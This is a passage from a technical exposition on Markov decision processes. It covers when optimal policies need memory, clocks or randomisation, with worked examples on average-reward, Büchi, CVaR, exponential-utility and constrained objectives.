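Suppose the agent always settles in state i. On each trip, it reaches state i with probability 2⁻ⁱ and then stays away for another 2ⁱ periods on average, so settling adds 1 to the expected length of a trip, whatever i is. The time before settling adds 2 − 2¹⁻ⁱ. The expected time between visits to the base is therefore 2 for i = 1, 2.5 for i = 2 and 2.998 for i = 10. It improves as i increases but never reaches 3. An agent that never settles doesn't get the extra 1, so its trips last 2 periods on average.

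Randomising doesn't help this time. The agent passes through each state at most once before it settles or returns, so a randomised stationary policy amounts to choosing the settling point at random at the start of each trip. An average of numbers that are all below 3 is also below 3, so every stationary policy costs more than 1/3 per period. The agent can do better by using a clock. It settles in state 1 for many periods, then in state 2 for many periods, and so on, and Ross shows that with suitable lengths the average cost is exactly 1/3.

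Hordijk calls Fisher and Ross's version "striking" because, under every deterministic stationary policy, the agent returns to each state within a finite expected time. The cause is therefore not that the agent drifts off to infinity, as it does on the staircase. In both cases, though, a sequence of ever better policies converges to a bad one.

Several conditions rule this out. Ross requires that, as γ approaches 1, the best discounted values of any two states differ by no more than a fixed amount. On the staircase, the gap between state 1 and very high states is about 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and 61 at γ = 0.999, and it keeps growing as γ approaches 1. Hordijk's conditions don't involve discounted values. For every ε > 0, there must be a finite set of states that contains the next state with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the current state and action, and no deterministic stationary policy may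 create two separate groups of states that the agent can't leave. Under these conditions, an optimal deterministic stationary policy exists. Hordijk applies this result to a warehouse that restocks against random demand.

Ross turns the average problem into a discounted one in the special case where every action in every state has a chance of at least α of sending the process to the same particular state. Each such jump restarts the process, much as the factory's closure ended the machine's run in the interpretation of γ above. The best policy for the average is then the best policy for a modified process with discount factor 1 − α.

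### Why a clock is enough for expected averages

Derman and Strauch's result implies that the agent in these examples needs to know at most the time in addition to the current state. The Markov policy that matches a given policy period by period has the same expected reward in every period, and so the same expected average reward, though it may have to randomise.

Stationary policies can also fall short when the action set is infinite. Suppose the agent that names a whole number n for a reward of 1 − 1/n now does so in every period. Any stationary policy, randomised or not, has the same expected reward in every period, and that reward is below 1. An agent that names t in period t has a long-run average of 1. Feĭnberg (1980) proved in *An ε-optimal control of finite Markov chain with average reward criterion* that with finitely many states and very general action sets, some deterministic Markov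 policy always comes within ε of the best average.

Two policies can have the same state and action probabilities in every period but differ in how events in different periods are related. For example, they can visit a state equally often on average, while one spreads the visits over all runs and the other concentrates them in a few. Objectives that depend on the whole run can therefore require a policy that uses more than the current state and the period.

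### Returning to a target for ever

One such objective, which computer scientists call a Büchi objective, is to visit a set of target states infinitely often. The agent maximises the probability of doing so. In a finite MDP, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

*Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) begins with a process in which an agent at home picks a number i and makes a trip. With probability 2⁻ⁱ it is lost, and otherwise it comes home and picks again. The agent succeeds if it returns home infinitely often. A stationary agent runs the same risk on every trip, so it is certain to get lost eventually. An agent with finite memory also fails, because it can use only finitely many levels of risk. An agent that picks 11, then 12, then 13 and so on has a total risk of at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. Every trip takes two periods, so this agent can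 work out its next number from a clock alone. No policy succeeds with probability 1, because even the first trip carries some risk.

Hill (1979) showed that near-optimal Markov policies always exist in gambling problems with finitely many states, even where every stationary policy is useless. According to Kiefer and colleagues, Hill also proved this for infinitely many states when the agent has a choice in only finitely many of them, and left the general question open. Hill and Pestien (1987) identified a broad class of objectives for which good Markov policies exist, including nearly all the classical expected payoffs. The Büchi question remained open until Kiefer and colleagues showed that the answer is no.

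The counterexample is a chain of larger and larger trees. The agent enters the nth tree with probability 1/n, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, it enters infinitely many. Inside a tree, it repeatedly chooses between a safe path and one that may reach a target but carries a risk of permanent loss. One target per tree is enough, so a good agent takes risks until it has reached a target in the current tree and then plays safe until the next tree. It needs one bit of memory to record whether it has reached that target. By playing safe throughout the first k trees, with k large enough, it can make its total risk arbitrarily small.

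An agent without that bit must act the same way at a given point in the tree whether or not it has already reached a target. Let tₙ be its probability of reaching a target in the nth tree without loss, and dₙ its probability of loss there. Kiefer and colleagues prove that dₙ is at least 0.008 tₙ for every stationary policy. The agent can reach infinitely many targets only if the sum of tₙ/n is infinite, and it has a chance of survival only if the sum of dₙ/n is finite. Because of the bound on dₙ, the second sum is infinite whenever the first is, so no stationary policy can meet both conditions.

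To make a clock useless as well, they lengthen some of the paths so that the agent can reach each state at only one time, and can therefore infer the time from the state. Every Markov policy succeeds with probability 0 in this process, although one bit of memory brings the probability as close to 1 as desired. A journal version, *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2026), repeats the negative answer.

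An agent that tracks the time and one extra bit can always come within ε of the best probability of visiting target states infinitely often, without randomising. If the state includes the time, no state ever recurs, and a run moves further and further from its start. Kiefer and colleagues divide the states into successive regions and allow a smaller loss of value in each one. The bit records whether the agent has reached a target in its current region and can move on to the next. If an exactly optimal policy exists, some deterministic stationary policy is also optimal. An optimal agent never takes a step that lowers its chance of success, so it doesn't need memory to limit its losses.

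An agent can need more memory when it faces an opponent. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2024) gives a game with finitely many states in which the agent and the opponent move at the same time. In this game, the agent achieves nothing with only a clock or only finite memory, and needs a clock and one bit of memory.

### When the agent must count its rewards

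A long-run average objective can need even more memory if it concerns the average of each run rather than the expected average. Suppose the agent maximises the probability that its long-run average reward is at least 0. *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* constructs a process with infinitely many states where a clock plus any finite amount of extra memory is not enough.

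In each stage of the process, the agent receives a random number of units i, between 0 and k, and then chooses how many units to give back. Giving back fewer units carries a greater risk of permanent loss, and only giving back the maximum carries none. If the agent gives back more than it received, it pulls its average below zero. If it gives back less, it takes an extra risk, and these risks add up over infinitely many stages. It must give back exactly what it received, so it has to remember i. Since k grows without limit from stage to stage, no finite memory is enough. The state again includes the time, so a clock adds nothing.

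A clock and a running total of rewards are together enough for near-optimal policies in every countable MDP with this long-run average objective. The total lets the agent work out how large a loss to accept. Neither the clock nor the total is always enough alone, even with finite extra memory and randomisation.

### Gimbert's conditions for finite processes

In finite MDPs the same average objective needs no memory. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a survey of how much memory strategies need, cites this contrast as an example of memory needs growing drastically from finite to infinite models. Gimbert (2007), in *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, found two conditions on the payoff that guarantee an optimal deterministic stationary policy in every finite MDP. A payoff φ assigns a number to each infinite sequence of rewards or other labels,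 and the agent maximises its expected value.

The payoff must be prefix-independent, which means that adding or removing a finite beginning never changes it. It must also be submixing. Cut two infinite sequences into finite pieces, u₀, u₁, … and v₀, v₁, …, and interleave them. The result must be worth no more than the better of the two:

φ(u₀v₀u₁v₁…) ≤ max{ φ(u₀u₁…), φ(v₀v₁…) }

Gimbert defines the long-run average as the highest value that the running average keeps coming close to. It meets the conditions because the running average of an interleaved sequence is always a weighted average of the running averages of its two parts. Visiting a target infinitely often also meets them, since an interleaved run does so only if at least one of its parts does. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because maximizing the discounted return needs no memory even though that return is not prefix-independent.

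Now suppose an agent in a hall must visit both the kitchen and the garden infinitely often. A run that visits only the kitchen or only the garden is worth 0, but interleaving one of each gives a run worth 1, so the payoff is not submixing. A deterministic stationary agent fails because it always leaves the hall by the same door. The agent can succeed by alternating between the doors, which takes one bit of memory, or by tossing a coin in the hall each time.

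Gimbert's proof removes actions one at a time. Take a state s with at least two actions and divide them into two groups. Each group gives a smaller process in which only its actions are available at s. A run that returns to s infinitely often consists of loops, each starting with an action from one group or the other. Collecting the loops by group gives two runs, one possible in each smaller process. By the submixing condition, the original run is worth no more than the better of these two. If a run returns to s only finitely often, prefix-independence lets Gimbert discard everything before the last visit. One of the smaller processes is therefore as good as the original, and repeating the step eventually leaves one action in each state. This never finishes on the staircase, because infinitely many of its states have more than one action.

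For some payoffs that are not submixing, an agent that can randomise still needs no memory. In *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, Dantam and Mayr (2026) study an agent that needs an average reward above 0 and must also satisfy a parity condition, a generalisation of the Büchi objective. Suppose the agent must visit a target infinitely often, and in each period it either rests and earns 1 or visits the target and loses 1. Neither choice works if the agent always makes it, because always resting misses the target and always visiting averages −1. Visiting with probability 0.1 in each period gives infinitely many visits and an average of 0.8. Dantam and Mayr prove that a randomised stationary policy is optimal for such objectives in every finite MDP, whereas a deterministic policy may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the process.

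The strict inequality matters because, if resting earns 0 and the average only has to be at least 0, the agent must visit the target infinitely often but with a frequency that falls to zero, for instance in periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. No finite-memory policy can do this, even with randomisation.

### Other ways of weighting time

Other evaluations besides the long-run average also give no weight to any single period. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) considers every way of assigning weights to sets of periods so that the weight of two non-overlapping sets combined is the sum of their weights, the total weight is 1 and each single period has weight 0. The agent's payoff is the weighted average of its expected rewards.

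The starting point is a theorem that Neyman published in 2023. It applies to evaluations that obey the time value of money principle, under which one stream of rewards is worth at least as much as another if its running total never falls below the other's. In every finite MDP, a single deterministic stationary policy is optimal for all such evaluations. Any deterministic stationary policy that is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1 has this property.

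The theorem fails without the principle. Suppose that in every odd period the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 in the next period. Suppose also that half the weight falls on periods 1, 5, 9 and so on, and half on periods 4, 8, 12 and so on. Alternating between the two choices, starting with the immediate reward, is worth 1, while every stationary policy, randomised or not, is worth 1/2.

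Flesch and colleagues then choose weights for which this small process has no optimal policy. Half the weight is spread evenly over the odd periods. The other half is on the even periods and, for every n, lies entirely on the multiples of 2ⁿ. An agent that takes the later reward only when it falls on a multiple of 2ⁿ collects all of the second half and loses only 2⁻ⁿ from the first, so its payoff is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. A larger n always gives a higher payoff, but an agent that never takes the later reward loses the second half and gets 1/2. They prove that no policy reaches 1, whatever memory or randomisation it uses.

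A more ordinary objective has the same problem. Suppose an agent maximizes half a discounted total plus half a long-run average, with discounted weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It earns 1 per period until it switches, 0 in the period of the switch, and 1.5 in every later period. Never switching is worth 1, and switching in period n is worth 1.25 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾. Switching in any period is therefore better than never switching, but switching one period later is always better still, so no policy is optimal.

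## Objectives about the spread of the total reward

Even an agent that knows its MDP completely may care about more than the average return. A pension fund may want the best chance of meeting its obligations, and a bank may want to limit its average loss in its worst years. These goals depend on how the total reward is spread around its mean, and an optimal policy for them often needs more than the current state.

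### A target that the mean ignores

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the process then moves to the same state in either case. In that state the agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the process ends. The agent wants to maximize the probability that its total reward is at least 2.

An agent that remembers what the coin paid should take the sure 1 if the coin paid 1, because that brings the total to exactly 2. If the coin paid 0, the sure 1 would bring the total only to 1, so the agent should gamble. It succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

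A Markov policy gambles with the same probability p whatever the coin paid. It succeeds with probability 1 − p/2 after a 1 and p/2 after a 0, so its overall chance of success is 0.5 for every p. Letting the policy depend on the period doesn't help, because the choice always comes in the second period. Memory would make no difference under the usual objective, because every policy has an expected total of 1.5.

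The Bellman proof fails because it assigns each state a single value. For an agent that maximises the mean, the reward already collected adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. In this example, an agent that has collected 1 can be certain of success from the state after the coin, while an agent that has collected 0 has an even chance, so no single number V(s) describes that state.

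Half of the occupancy proof survives. The remembering agent gambles half the time, and a memoryless agent with p = 0.5 has exactly the same occupancy measure. But the linearity of the expected return, which finished the proof, has no counterpart here, because the two agents' totals are spread differently:

| Policy | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 | Chance of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
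| Gamble only if the coin paid 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Gamble with probability 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Blackwell's principle of irrelevant information does not apply to this game, even though the coin is independent of the gamble's outcome. The principle requires the payoff to depend only on the state, the action and chance, and success here also depends on the coin.

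### Adding the reward so far to the state

Splitting the state after the coin toss into two, "0 in hand" and "1 in hand", fixes this. The enlarged process gives no reward until the end, when it gives 1 if the total is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is the probability of success, so the problem is again an ordinary MDP with a fixed horizon, and some deterministic Markov policy on the enlarged states is optimal.

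The agent can equally well track the return it still needs, as *R2L* (2025) does for the probability of exceeding a return threshold. With discount factor γ, an agent that needs ρ and receives r must then get (ρ − r)/γ from the next period on, discounted to that period. For example, if it needs 2, receives 1 and γ = 0.9, it must get about 1.11 from the rest of the run.

The same idea works for conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure that banking regulators use. The CVaR of a return at level α is the average over the worst α share of outcomes. If an outcome straddles the edge of that share, only the part of its probability inside the share counts. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α falls to 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Value at risk, an older measure, is the outcome at the edge, so it doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond the edge are.

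CVaR can require memory. Suppose the coin pays 0 or 2, the gamble pays 3 or 0, the sure option still pays 1, and α = 0.5. An agent that always takes the sure 1 ends with 1 or 3, so the worst half of its outcomes averages 1. An agent that always gambles ends with 0, 2, 3 or 5, and its worst half also averages 1, as does that of any mixture of the two. But an agent that gambles only after a 0 ends with 0 a quarter of the time and with 3 otherwise, so its worst half averages 1.5. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a similar seven-state example, in which every policy that ignores the history has a CVaR of 0.5 and one that uses it does better.

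Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, showed how to optimise CVaR by enlarging the state. (Average value at risk is another name for CVaR.) They start from a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev had found. For returns it reads

CVaR_α(R) = max over z of [ z − (1/α) E[(z − R)⁺] ]

where (z − R)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return R falls below the threshold z, or zero if it doesn't. The agent wants the policy that makes this as large as possible, so it has two things to choose, z and the policy. It can therefore fix z, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall, and then pick the best z.

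With z fixed, the problem is again an MDP with a reward only at the end, provided the state includes how much of z remains. In the example with z = 3, an agent whose coin paid 0 still needs 3. It should gamble, because the average shortfall is 1.5 with the gamble and 2 with the sure 1. An agent whose coin paid 2 needs only 1 and should take the sure payment. The overall expected shortfall is 0.75, so the formula gives 3 − 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. Thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 give 1, 1 and 0.5, so 3 is the best choice. This cautious objective makes the agent gamble when it is behind, because it will probably end up below the threshold anyway, and there only the average matters.

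For problems with a fixed number of periods, Bäuerle and Ott proved that an optimal policy needs only the state and the updated threshold, and gave conditions under which such a policy exists. They also treated discounted problems without a last period.

They give another example in which the usual logic of dynamic programming fails under CVaR. An agent can either wait for free or pay 0.5 to be safe for good. If it waits, it stays where it is with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to a state that costs 1 per period. There are two periods, γ is 0.4 and the agent minimises the average cost in the worst half of cases. Waiting twice and waiting once before paying both score 0.4, because the worst half consists of the runs that reach the costly state. Paying in the last period has no benefit, since nothing comes afterwards, but its discounted cost of 0.2 falls in the better half of the runs,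 which the objective doesn't count. An agent that minimises the mean would never be indifferent to such a payment.

Adding the accumulated reward to the state can greatly increase the number of states. Ten coin flips that each give a reward of 0 or 1 can produce only 11 undiscounted totals, but with γ = 0.9 all 1,024 sequences give different discounted totals. In general, the accumulated reward is a real number, so a finite process becomes one with a continuum of states.

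*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes how others extended the method to general expected utilities in 2014 and to a wider family of risk measures in 2021. An expected utility is the mean of some function of the return, such as its square or an indicator that it exceeds a target. In each case the running total helps because the objective concerns the whole return from the start of the run, and an agent partway through can work out how its next action affects that return only if it knows what it has already collected.

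### Which objectives need no running total

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which objectives dynamic programming can optimise exactly without enlarging the state. They considered problems with a fixed number of periods and no discounting. Working backwards from the end, the method computes the whole probability distribution of future reward in each state and picks the action whose distribution scores best on the objective. Among continuous objectives, the method is guaranteed to find an optimal policy in every MDP only for the mean, exponential utilities, and objectives that rank distributions in the same way as one of these, even though it keeps the whole distribution.

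The exponential utility of a return R is

−(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θR)]

An agent dislikes spread when θ is positive and likes it when θ is negative, and the formula approaches the mean as θ approaches 0. A reward c already received multiplies E[e^(−θR)] by e^(−θc) whichever action comes next, so it never changes which action is better. In the original coin game with θ = 1, the gamble between 2 and 0 is worth about 0.57 and the sure payment is worth 1. If the coin paid 1, these values rise to 1.57 and 2, and the agent still prefers the sure payment.

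Marthe and colleagues derive their result from two properties that any such objective must have. One of them, the translation property, requires that adding the same amount to two distributions never reverses the preference between them. The chance of reaching 2 violates this property because the gamble is better when the reward so far is 0, but the sure 1 is better when it is 1.

The independence property requires that if one distribution is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. CVaR violates this. At level 0.5, a sure 1 is better than the gamble between 3 and 0, because the worst half of the gamble is 0. If each is mixed half and half with a sure 3, the mixture with the sure 1 has a CVaR of 1 and the mixture with the gamble has 1.5, so the order reverses. Adding the 3 changes which of the gamble's results belong to the worst half.

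A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that a continuous objective with the independence property ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function. If the objective also has the translation property, that utility function must be linear, which gives the mean, or exponential.

With the exponential utility, the agent can follow the best policy it has found for the remaining periods regardless of how it reached its current state. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) calls this the principle of optimality and notes that other risk measures generally lack it.

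### Exponential utility with discounting

With discounting, even the exponential utility needs a clock. If the first reward is r and the return from the next period on is G, the total is r + γG, and

e^(−θ(r + γG)) = e^(−θr) × e^(−(θγ)G)

The agent faces the same kind of problem in each period, but the risk parameter is θ in the first period, θγ in the second, θγ² in the third, and so on. The Bellman recursion still works, but it links the values at θ to the values at θγ, so no single operator applies in every period.

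Suppose an agent chooses in every period between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 3 or 0 with equal chance, with θ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The gamble is better when the risk parameter is below about 0.481. The parameter is 0.531 in the seventh period and 0.478 in the eighth, so the agent should take the sure 1 for the first seven periods and gamble in every later one, and no stationary policy can do as well. The best choice changes because discounting shrinks the stakes, which makes the agent almost indifferent to risk.

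*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) cites two older results about finite processes that fit this pattern. Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 that Markov policies are enough, and Jaquette showed in 1976 that some optimal policy becomes stationary after finitely many periods. It is usually hard to find out when this happens, because the time depends on quantities the agent doesn't know.

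In 1975, Porteus proposed removing the policy's dependence on time by keeping the risk parameter fixed at every step of the recursion. This restores a single contraction operator and with it an optimal stationary policy, but for a different objective. Thoppe and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can play safe and earn 0, or earn 1 with a 1% chance of falling into a state where it receives −10 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, taking the risk has a slightly higher expected return, 0.92 against 0.83 for playing safe for one step and then taking the risk. Under Porteus's criterion with a risk parameter of 0.1, playing safe is worth 0 and taking the risk about −47.6, so the agent always plays safe. An agent that maximises the exponential utility of its discounted return would also play safe at first, but would start taking the risk once discounting had made the possible loss small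 enough.

The two criteria can rank even stationary policies differently. Thoppe and colleagues show that when rewards are never negative and every policy eventually brings the process to an end, the optimal values of the two criteria differ by at most a constant times 1 − γ. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, tested two learners that use Porteus's criterion on a slippery grid beside a cliff. With a tiny risk parameter, one of them behaved much like an ordinary learner, which stayed close to the edge. With a parameter of 10, both took safer routes further from the edge.

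### Keeping whole distributions and a running total

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The agent records the distribution of future reward, as in Marthe and colleagues' work, and also adds a running total of reward, called the stock, to the state. After a reward r, the stock changes from c to (c + r)/γ. The user chooses its starting value, so a user who wants a return above 2 can start it at −2 and ask for a final total above 0.

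With the stock, the objective no longer needs the translation property, because the agent can choose different actions at different levels of accumulated reward. The objective still needs something close to independence. With a fixed number of periods and no discounting, the method can therefore optimise every expected utility, including the probability of reaching a target and the expected squared distance from one.

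Discounting adds the condition that multiplying every total by γ must not reverse a preference. The probability that the total exceeds 0 meets this condition, because multiplying by a positive γ never changes a total's sign. The probability that the total exceeds a fixed margin of 1 does not, because a total of 1.05 becomes 0.945 when γ = 0.9.

If there is also no last period, Pires and colleagues' guarantee requires that the objective change only slightly when the return distribution changes slightly. CVaR meets this condition, but the probability of exceeding a target does not. In their example, an agent that wants a discounted return above 0 can take a reward of 1 and stop, or receive 0 and face the same choice again. Taking the reward tomorrow is just as good as taking it today, so waiting always ties for best. A greedy agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting therefore waits for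 ever and gets nothing. When the agent maximises the mean, the Bellman proof allows any tied action because discounting shrinks the value of a postponed reward towards zero, whereas the probability of a positive return stays the same however long the reward is postponed.

Pires and colleagues also built a learning agent on these principles and trained it to play the video game Pong. A single trained agent could aim for different final scores, depending on the stock it started with.

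The running total is the right thing to remember only if the goal depends on that total. For instance, an agent judged on the best of several attempts has to remember something else.

### A disputed shortcut for CVaR

Because the running total can take any real value, researchers looked for a quantity that would be easier to handle as part of the state. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proposed a risk level between 0 and 1.

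Their method uses an equivalent definition of CVaR at level α, as the lowest mean return an adversary can bring about by changing the probabilities of the outcomes without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. At α = 0.5, for example, the adversary doubles the probabilities of the worst half of outcomes and sets the other probabilities to zero. Pflug and Pichler had shown how to split this change into steps. When the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, the risk level there changes from y to yξ, and the calculation continues from that state at the new level.

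Chow and colleagues turned this into a Bellman equation for pairs of states and risk levels. They stated that its solution is the best achievable CVaR and that a stationary policy on these pairs attains it, so one calculation would give the best policies for all risk levels. Several other groups built on the method.

In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Hau, Delage and colleagues refuted the optimality claim with a single-decision problem. The process starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₁ the agent either takes 0 or gambles, losing 50 with probability 0.4 and winning 100 with probability 0.6. In s₂ it receives 10 and has no choice. The goal is to maximize CVaR at level 0.5.

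If the agent takes 0, the worst half of its outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the outcomes are −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The worst half consists of the −50 and part of the 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best CVaR is therefore 0.

In the adversary's version, the adversary shifts the starting probabilities so that s₁ has weight w and s₂ has weight 1 − w. The risk level in s₁ then happens to equal w. The values are:

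| Agent's choice in s₁ | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 1 | Lowest over all w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | −14 | 4 | 40 | −14 |

For the true CVaR, the agent commits to a row and then the adversary picks w, so the agent gets the larger of the two rows' lowest values, which is 0. The risk-level method reverses this order. It finds the best action in s₁ separately for each risk level, so the agent in effect sees w before choosing. At w = 1 the agent would gamble and get 40, and at w = 0.4 it would take 0 and get 6. The adversary does best with w = 0.6, so the method gives 4, which no policy achieves. The two actions also tie at that level, so the method may pick the gamble, whose real CVaR is −14. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the error comes from the order of the choices.

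Hau and colleagues confirm that the step-by-step calculation is correct for a policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level, because the order of optimisation makes no difference when the agent has nothing left to choose. They also prove that a similar method works for value at risk. They write value at risk as a maximum over risk levels, and the agent's choice is also a maximum, so the order of the two doesn't matter.

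Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, looked for the cause in the policies the method produces. They proved that the value the method assigns to a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, and that the two differ when the risk levels behind them conflict. Hau and colleagues' problem has such a conflict. Suppose a policy takes 0 in s₁ at levels up to 0.6 and gambles at higher levels. The method assigns s₁ a level of 0.6, so the agent takes 0. But then the worst half of the agent's outcomes are exactly the runs that start in s₁. This corresponds to a level of 1 in s₁, where the same policy would have gambled.

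Godbout and Durand also examined whether one policy could be optimal for every starting risk level, which had been a main attraction of the method. In a version of the problem with three actions in s₁, agents that start at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach s₁ at level 0.5, but the optimal action there is different for each. So no policy that depends only on the state and the risk level can be optimal for all three, whatever algorithm computes it. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

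Hau and colleagues point out that adding the reward so far to the state avoids the problem, because Bäuerle and Ott's formula has no adversary. The agent maximises over its policy and the threshold z, in either order. In Hau and colleagues' example, every z from 0 to 10 gives a value of 0, with the agent taking 0 in s₁, and any other z gives a lower value.

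## Objectives about visits, limits and repeated attempts

Some goals concern which states an agent visits or what resources it uses. A patrol robot should spread its time over a building, and a delivery firm may have to keep its fuel costs under a limit. Whether an optimal policy for such a goal needs memory depends on how visits are counted.

Memory doesn't help if the goal depends only on the expected number of visits to each state and action, because every policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure, though the counterpart may have to randomise. Memory can help when the goal depends on the visits the agent makes in one run, since two policies with the same expected visits can then score differently.

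*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* illustrates the difference with a single state in which the agent either continues or stops. At γ = 0.9, an agent that continues three times and then stops has the same expected discounted visits as a stationary agent that stops with probability 0.212 in every period. But the first agent always stops in the fourth period, while the second does so about one time in ten.

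### Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP has a reward to maximise and one or more costs that the agent must keep within limits. Suppose there is one state and two actions. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost per period must not exceed 0.5. Always choosing A breaks the limit, and always choosing B earns nothing. An agent that chooses A with probability p has an average reward of p and an average cost of p, so the best stationary policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 and earns 0.5 per period on average. No history-dependent policy earns more, because reward and cost are equal in every period.

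A clock can replace the coin. An agent that alternates between A and B also earns 0.5, without randomising.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why replacing the limit with a penalty, so that the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, fails. In this example, A is worth 1 − λ per period. If λ is below 1, the agent should always choose A, and if it is above 1, it should always choose B. If λ is exactly 1, every policy ties, including the one that always chooses A and breaks the limit, so no value of λ makes the coin toss the only optimal policy.

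According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), Feinberg and Shwartz showed in 1996 that with a single limit and a fixed starting state, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, and there only between two actions. This is because the limit adds one condition to those that define the polytope of occupancy measures, so a corner can have one more non-zero entry than there are visited states.

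That result assumes that rewards and costs have the same discount factor. If they don't, the agent may need a clock. In the one-state example, suppose rewards are discounted by 0.9 and costs by 0.5 per period, and the total discounted cost is limited to 1. Tossing a coin every period earns 5. Choosing B in the first period and A ever after costs 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 and earns 9, because later costs shrink faster than later rewards. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in 1999 that with two unequal discount factors, some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary from a certain period on.

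Randomising can be hard to justify to a customer or a regulator, so a designer may insist on a deterministic stationary policy. Even deciding whether any such policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for many other problems that seem to have none. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this using a map of N towns linked by one-way roads. The agent earns 1 whenever it leaves home, so if it returns every m steps its discounted total is 1/(1 − γᵐ). An upper and a lower limit together require this total to be exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ). The agent can meet both limits only by making a round trip that visits every town exactly once, and deciding whether a map allows such a trip is known to be NP-hard. If the agent may randomise, the same check only requires solving a set of linear inequalities, which is fast.

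All these limits apply to expected cost, so individual runs may overspend. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of exceeding the budget, for example to below 1%. An agent with random costs then has reason to track what it has spent, just as an agent with a target return has to track what it has earned. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the first polynomial-time approximation methods for chance constraints, and for deterministic policies under several limits on expected cost.

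### Why the starting state matters

Without limits, a single policy is optimal from every starting state. Another example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that a limit can change this. An agent on the left can stay there, which earns nothing, or cross to the right, which earns 1 but scores −1 on a second measure, such as safety. An agent on the right earns 1 and scores 1 on safety whatever it does. Only the first period counts, and the expected safety score must be at least 0.

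The best choice on the left depends on how often the agent starts somewhere else. If the agent always starts on the left, it must stay there. If it starts on the left with probability 0.8, the other starts contribute 0.2 to the expected safety score, which offsets crossing in a quarter of the left starts, so the best policy stays with probability 0.75. If at least half the starts are on the right, the agent can always cross.

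The same thing can happen partway through a run. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example from Haviv (1996). From the start, the agent is equally likely to go to a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states or to a junction. At the junction it can choose a route with a reward of 10 per period, or one with a reward of 20 that puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. An agent that begins at the junction should take the higher-reward route. An agent that comes from the start must not, because its overall expected share would be (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%.

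Chong and colleagues show that the policy is still optimal at the junction if the limit there is adjusted for what the other branch uses, which makes it 5% here. A rule that is optimal from both starting points must therefore depend on where the run began.

Haviv blamed the form of the constraint, since an agent at the junction knows it will never enter the other region. Chong and colleagues also find the dependence troubling, and point out that the adjustment can make a limit too loose. If chance sent the agent to the junction only 10% of the time, and the agent would otherwise spend 10% of its time in the other region in bad states, it could spend up to 35% of its time in bad states after reaching the junction. Chong and colleagues recommend constraining only what the decision maker can control.

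### Covering both sides in one run

Suppose an agent starts in the centre of a building with one room on each side. It first moves left or right with equal probability, returns to the centre, and then chooses a side. Its goal is to see both rooms. An agent that remembers the first room picks the other one and always succeeds. A Markov agent goes left with some probability p, whichever room it saw first, so it succeeds with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p.

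Entropy illustrates how a goal about expected visits differs from one about a single run. It is higher when an agent spreads its time more evenly. Each run has four visits, two of them to the centre.

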